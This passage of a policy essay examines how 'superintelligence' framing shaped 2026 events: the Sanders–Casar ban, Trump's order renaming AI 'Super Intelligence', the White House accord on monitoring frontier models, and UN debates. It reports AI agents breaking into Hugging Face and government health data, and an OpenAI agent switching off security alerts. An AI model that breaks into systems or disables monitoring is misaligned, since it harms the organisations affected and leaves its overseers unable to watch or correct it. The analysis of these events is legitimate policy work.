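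Several European governments wanted to go further. Two days before the Council met, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. Emmanuel Macron and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, pressed for stronger controls at the General Assembly. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address. In all, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate mentioned AI, whereas four years earlier only five did.

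The Future of Life Institute published its response to that week under the headline "World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race". But in *Statement*, the response itself, Aguirre (2026) wrote about "uncontrollable AI systems" and never used the word "superintelligence". He asked every country to require licences before both development and release, hold executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, halt recursive self-improvement, and exclude unsafe companies from its national market. These demands are stricter than anything Altman or Amodei requested, and governments could adopt all of them without defining superintelligence.

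The EU already regulates advanced AI without using the term "superintelligence". Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the same threshold that Sanders and Casar chose for their pause. Developers of models above that threshold must test them and reduce the risks, but they don't have to stop developing them.

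### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September. That same week he proposed renaming the technology, arguing that the word "artificial" made it sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The first won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. According to Stanciuc, the order Trump signed on 29 September mentions no other consultation.

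The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as "ushering in Super Intelligence". It argues that the old name, "artificial intelligence", implies that the tools merely copy human thinking. The computer scientist John McCarthy introduced that name in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop.

The executive order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. It doesn't apply to existing laws, regulations, contracts or grants. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that the new term covers everything federal law already defines as AI. That means any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings.

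A spam filter and a 1990s chess program both meet this definition, though neither is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The order therefore fails the replacement test, since its whole purpose is to exchange one name for another. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) described the order as an attempt to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art".

One part of the order could eventually have a larger effect. It gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" and any changes to the existing definition of AI. A week after the deadline, there seems to be no public report of whether he met it, though he could have sent the president a draft without publishing it. Until Congress changes the definition, American law covers the same systems as before.

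### The White House accord

Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with Brockman for OpenAI. It is two pages long, including the signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of protection that companies with frontier models agreed to set up:

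1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from getting into computer systems without permission.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these people.

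The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord creates no legal duty, though it allows that Congress or regulators might later turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

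The second layer addresses a real failure. OpenAI wasn't running its own monitoring system on the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and a team whose job was to check that monitors were on might have noticed. On 3 October, four days after the signing, an OpenAI agent switched off alerts to the company's security team. The incident came too soon to be a fair test of the accord, but it showed why somebody needs to check the monitors continually.

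On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Companies have until 31 December to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before the standards are settled. This may be sensible, since finding an auditor takes time, but the auditors' earliest reports will be hard to compare.

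The accord would mean the same if its title said "AI" instead of "superintelligence." It doesn't limit how capable a model can become, so a company could build a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense while following all four steps. Microsoft, which has a superintelligence team, did not sign it, and neither did Safe Superintelligence or Recursive Superintelligence.

### A danger to forbid or a prize to win

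Sanders and Casar use "superintelligence" for something they think nobody should build, and according to their summary, the ban would make it American policy to seek agreements against it worldwide. The administration uses nearly the same word for a technology in which it wants America to lead. Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. On the morning he signed the order, Trump promised not to "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the industrial revolution. A few days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

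People who want to beat China to superintelligence and people who want nobody to build it can favour some of the same policies. Export controls on chips, for example, could help with both aims. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the winner could control what it had built and whether its rivals would agree to stop.

A made-up example shows how much depends on the second question. Suppose winning the race is worth 10 to a country, losing it costs 10, and losing control of the AI costs everybody 100. A country with a 70% chance of winning can expect a gain of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10, or 4, as long as the AI stays under control. If p is the chance that whoever wins loses control, racing is worth:

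4 × (1 − p) − 100 × p

An agreement under which nobody builds the AI is worth 0. Racing is better than this only if p is below about 4%. But if the country stops alone and its rival carries on, its expected result is:

−10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p

Stopping alone is worse than racing whenever the risk of losing control is below 100%. A government could therefore put the risk at 50% and still decide to race, if it was sure the other side would never stop. The example assumes that both countries are equally likely to lose control and that competition doesn't make either more careless. If racing did make an accident more likely, stopping alone would look better.

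Kratsios's answer to the Council matters because a government that rules out international limits has removed the main alternative to racing, whatever it thinks of the danger. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, so the two countries can reach some agreement. But cooperating on incidents is much easier than agreeing to give up something both want.

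### What the renaming does to campaigns and bills

The order doesn't change what the Sanders and Casar bill or the October 2025 statement covers, because each has its own definition of superintelligence.

Campaigners have more trouble with people who don't read the definitions. Someone who learns the term from a federal website could reasonably think a ban on superintelligence would cover chatbots, weather forecasts and software that reads medical scans. Polls in 2026 found that Americans wanted to slow AI more than they wanted to stop it, so this misunderstanding would probably reduce support for a ban. Pollsters will also have to define the word in their questions, or they won't know which meaning people had in mind.

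The change could help campaigners, because people may find it easier to believe that present AI is powerful enough to need strict rules if the government calls it "Super Intelligence". Nobody seems to have tested which effect is stronger.

Officials have lost a useful distinction between AI and superintelligence. Before September, an agency could write that AI was in wide use and that superintelligence did not yet exist. Under the order, it would have to find another phrase for the second idea. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that companies may find "SI" in federal documents while state laws, contracts and their own policies still use "AI". The two terms may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in others. Wiley Rein adds that federal language could drift away from international standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary AI standards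 for the United States, has begun to use the new term in its communications.

If Kratsios's definition of "Super Intelligence" covers all AI and Congress adopts it, American law might one day fund "Super Intelligence" research under one act and imprison people for building superintelligence under another. Judges could handle that, because laws often define the same word differently, but it would make political debate very confusing. If he instead defined the term by what an AI can do, campaigners could cite an official definition.

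The confusion is limited so far. The order binds only the executive branch, and the older meaning is still in use elsewhere. A month later, Bryson Gillette published a poll on whether companies should build superintelligent AI, a question that makes sense only if they haven't already built it.

Trump proposed the name less than three weeks after Sanders and Casar announced their bill. But the reasons he gave were about how the word "artificial" sounds, and his poll offered "superior intelligence" as the only alternative. There is no good evidence that he chose the name to weaken the campaign for a ban.

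### How much the word explains

The order of events gives some idea of what moved governments in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Incident or warning | Policy move |
|---|---|---|
| March | | Sanders proposes the data-centre moratorium |
| May–July | OpenAI's agents reach the internet and break into Hugging Face | |
| July–August | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclose break-ins; employees of AI companies ask for tools to slow development | |
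| 3 September | Brockman suggests that Astra may qualify as AGI | Sanders and Casar announce their ban |
| 21 September | A UN scientific panel warns that safeguards are "unravelling" | 22 countries declare that AI must stay under human control |
| 22 September | Guterres calls for "responsible pacing" | Trump rejects international governance of AI |
| 23 September | Altman and Amodei warn the Security Council; Australia reveals that an OpenAI agent got into government health data | Sanders and Casar introduce their ban; Britain promises to seek global standards |
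| 29 September | The New York Times reports that OpenAI's executives brushed aside safety warnings before the hacking | Trump signs the renaming order and the accord |
| 3–4 October | An OpenAI agent switches off security alerts | Trump announces the "Super Intelligence Force" |
| 3 December | | The White House sets deadlines under the accord |

The accord is the easiest measure to explain. A few weeks after three of its companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems, the companies in the accord promised to prevent such hacking. Basu calls the accord Washington's response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far. OpenAI's leaders had been writing about superintelligence since 2023, so the more recent incidents were probably the main reason for the accord.

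The incidents also help to explain the Security Council meeting. The UN's scientific panel had described the attack on Hugging Face just as the General Assembly opened, and the head of Hugging Face spoke alongside the head of the company that had trained the agents. The break-ins could have led to a meeting about computer security, but the Council discussed loss of human control, which people who feared superintelligence had argued for years was the main danger. The idea of superintelligence therefore seems to have influenced the meeting, even though Altman and Amodei gave their main warnings about "AI".

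The renaming order, by contrast, reflected Trump's liking for the sound of "Super Intelligence". Neither an incident nor fear of a superhuman machine explains why a government would start using the term for a spam filter. Companies had already made the term familiar, which may have helped, but the order contains no mention of advice from them.

The framing had its clearest effect on the Sanders and Casar ban, which targets superintelligence itself. The ban also has a direct link to the campaigners. A Roll Call photograph shows Sanders speaking on 15 September at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Future of Life Institute project, eight days before he introduced the bill.

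Sanders already knew about the campaign in March, when he quoted the October 2025 statement but still proposed a moratorium on data centres. Between his two bills, AI agents broke into outside companies and the developers' own employees asked for a way to slow down. That suggests the incidents made him willing to go further, and the campaigners' idea then determined what he tried to ban. He is only one senator, though, and other things changed over the same six months: AI solved famous mathematical problems, Anthropic's employees warned of mass death, and a national election came much closer.
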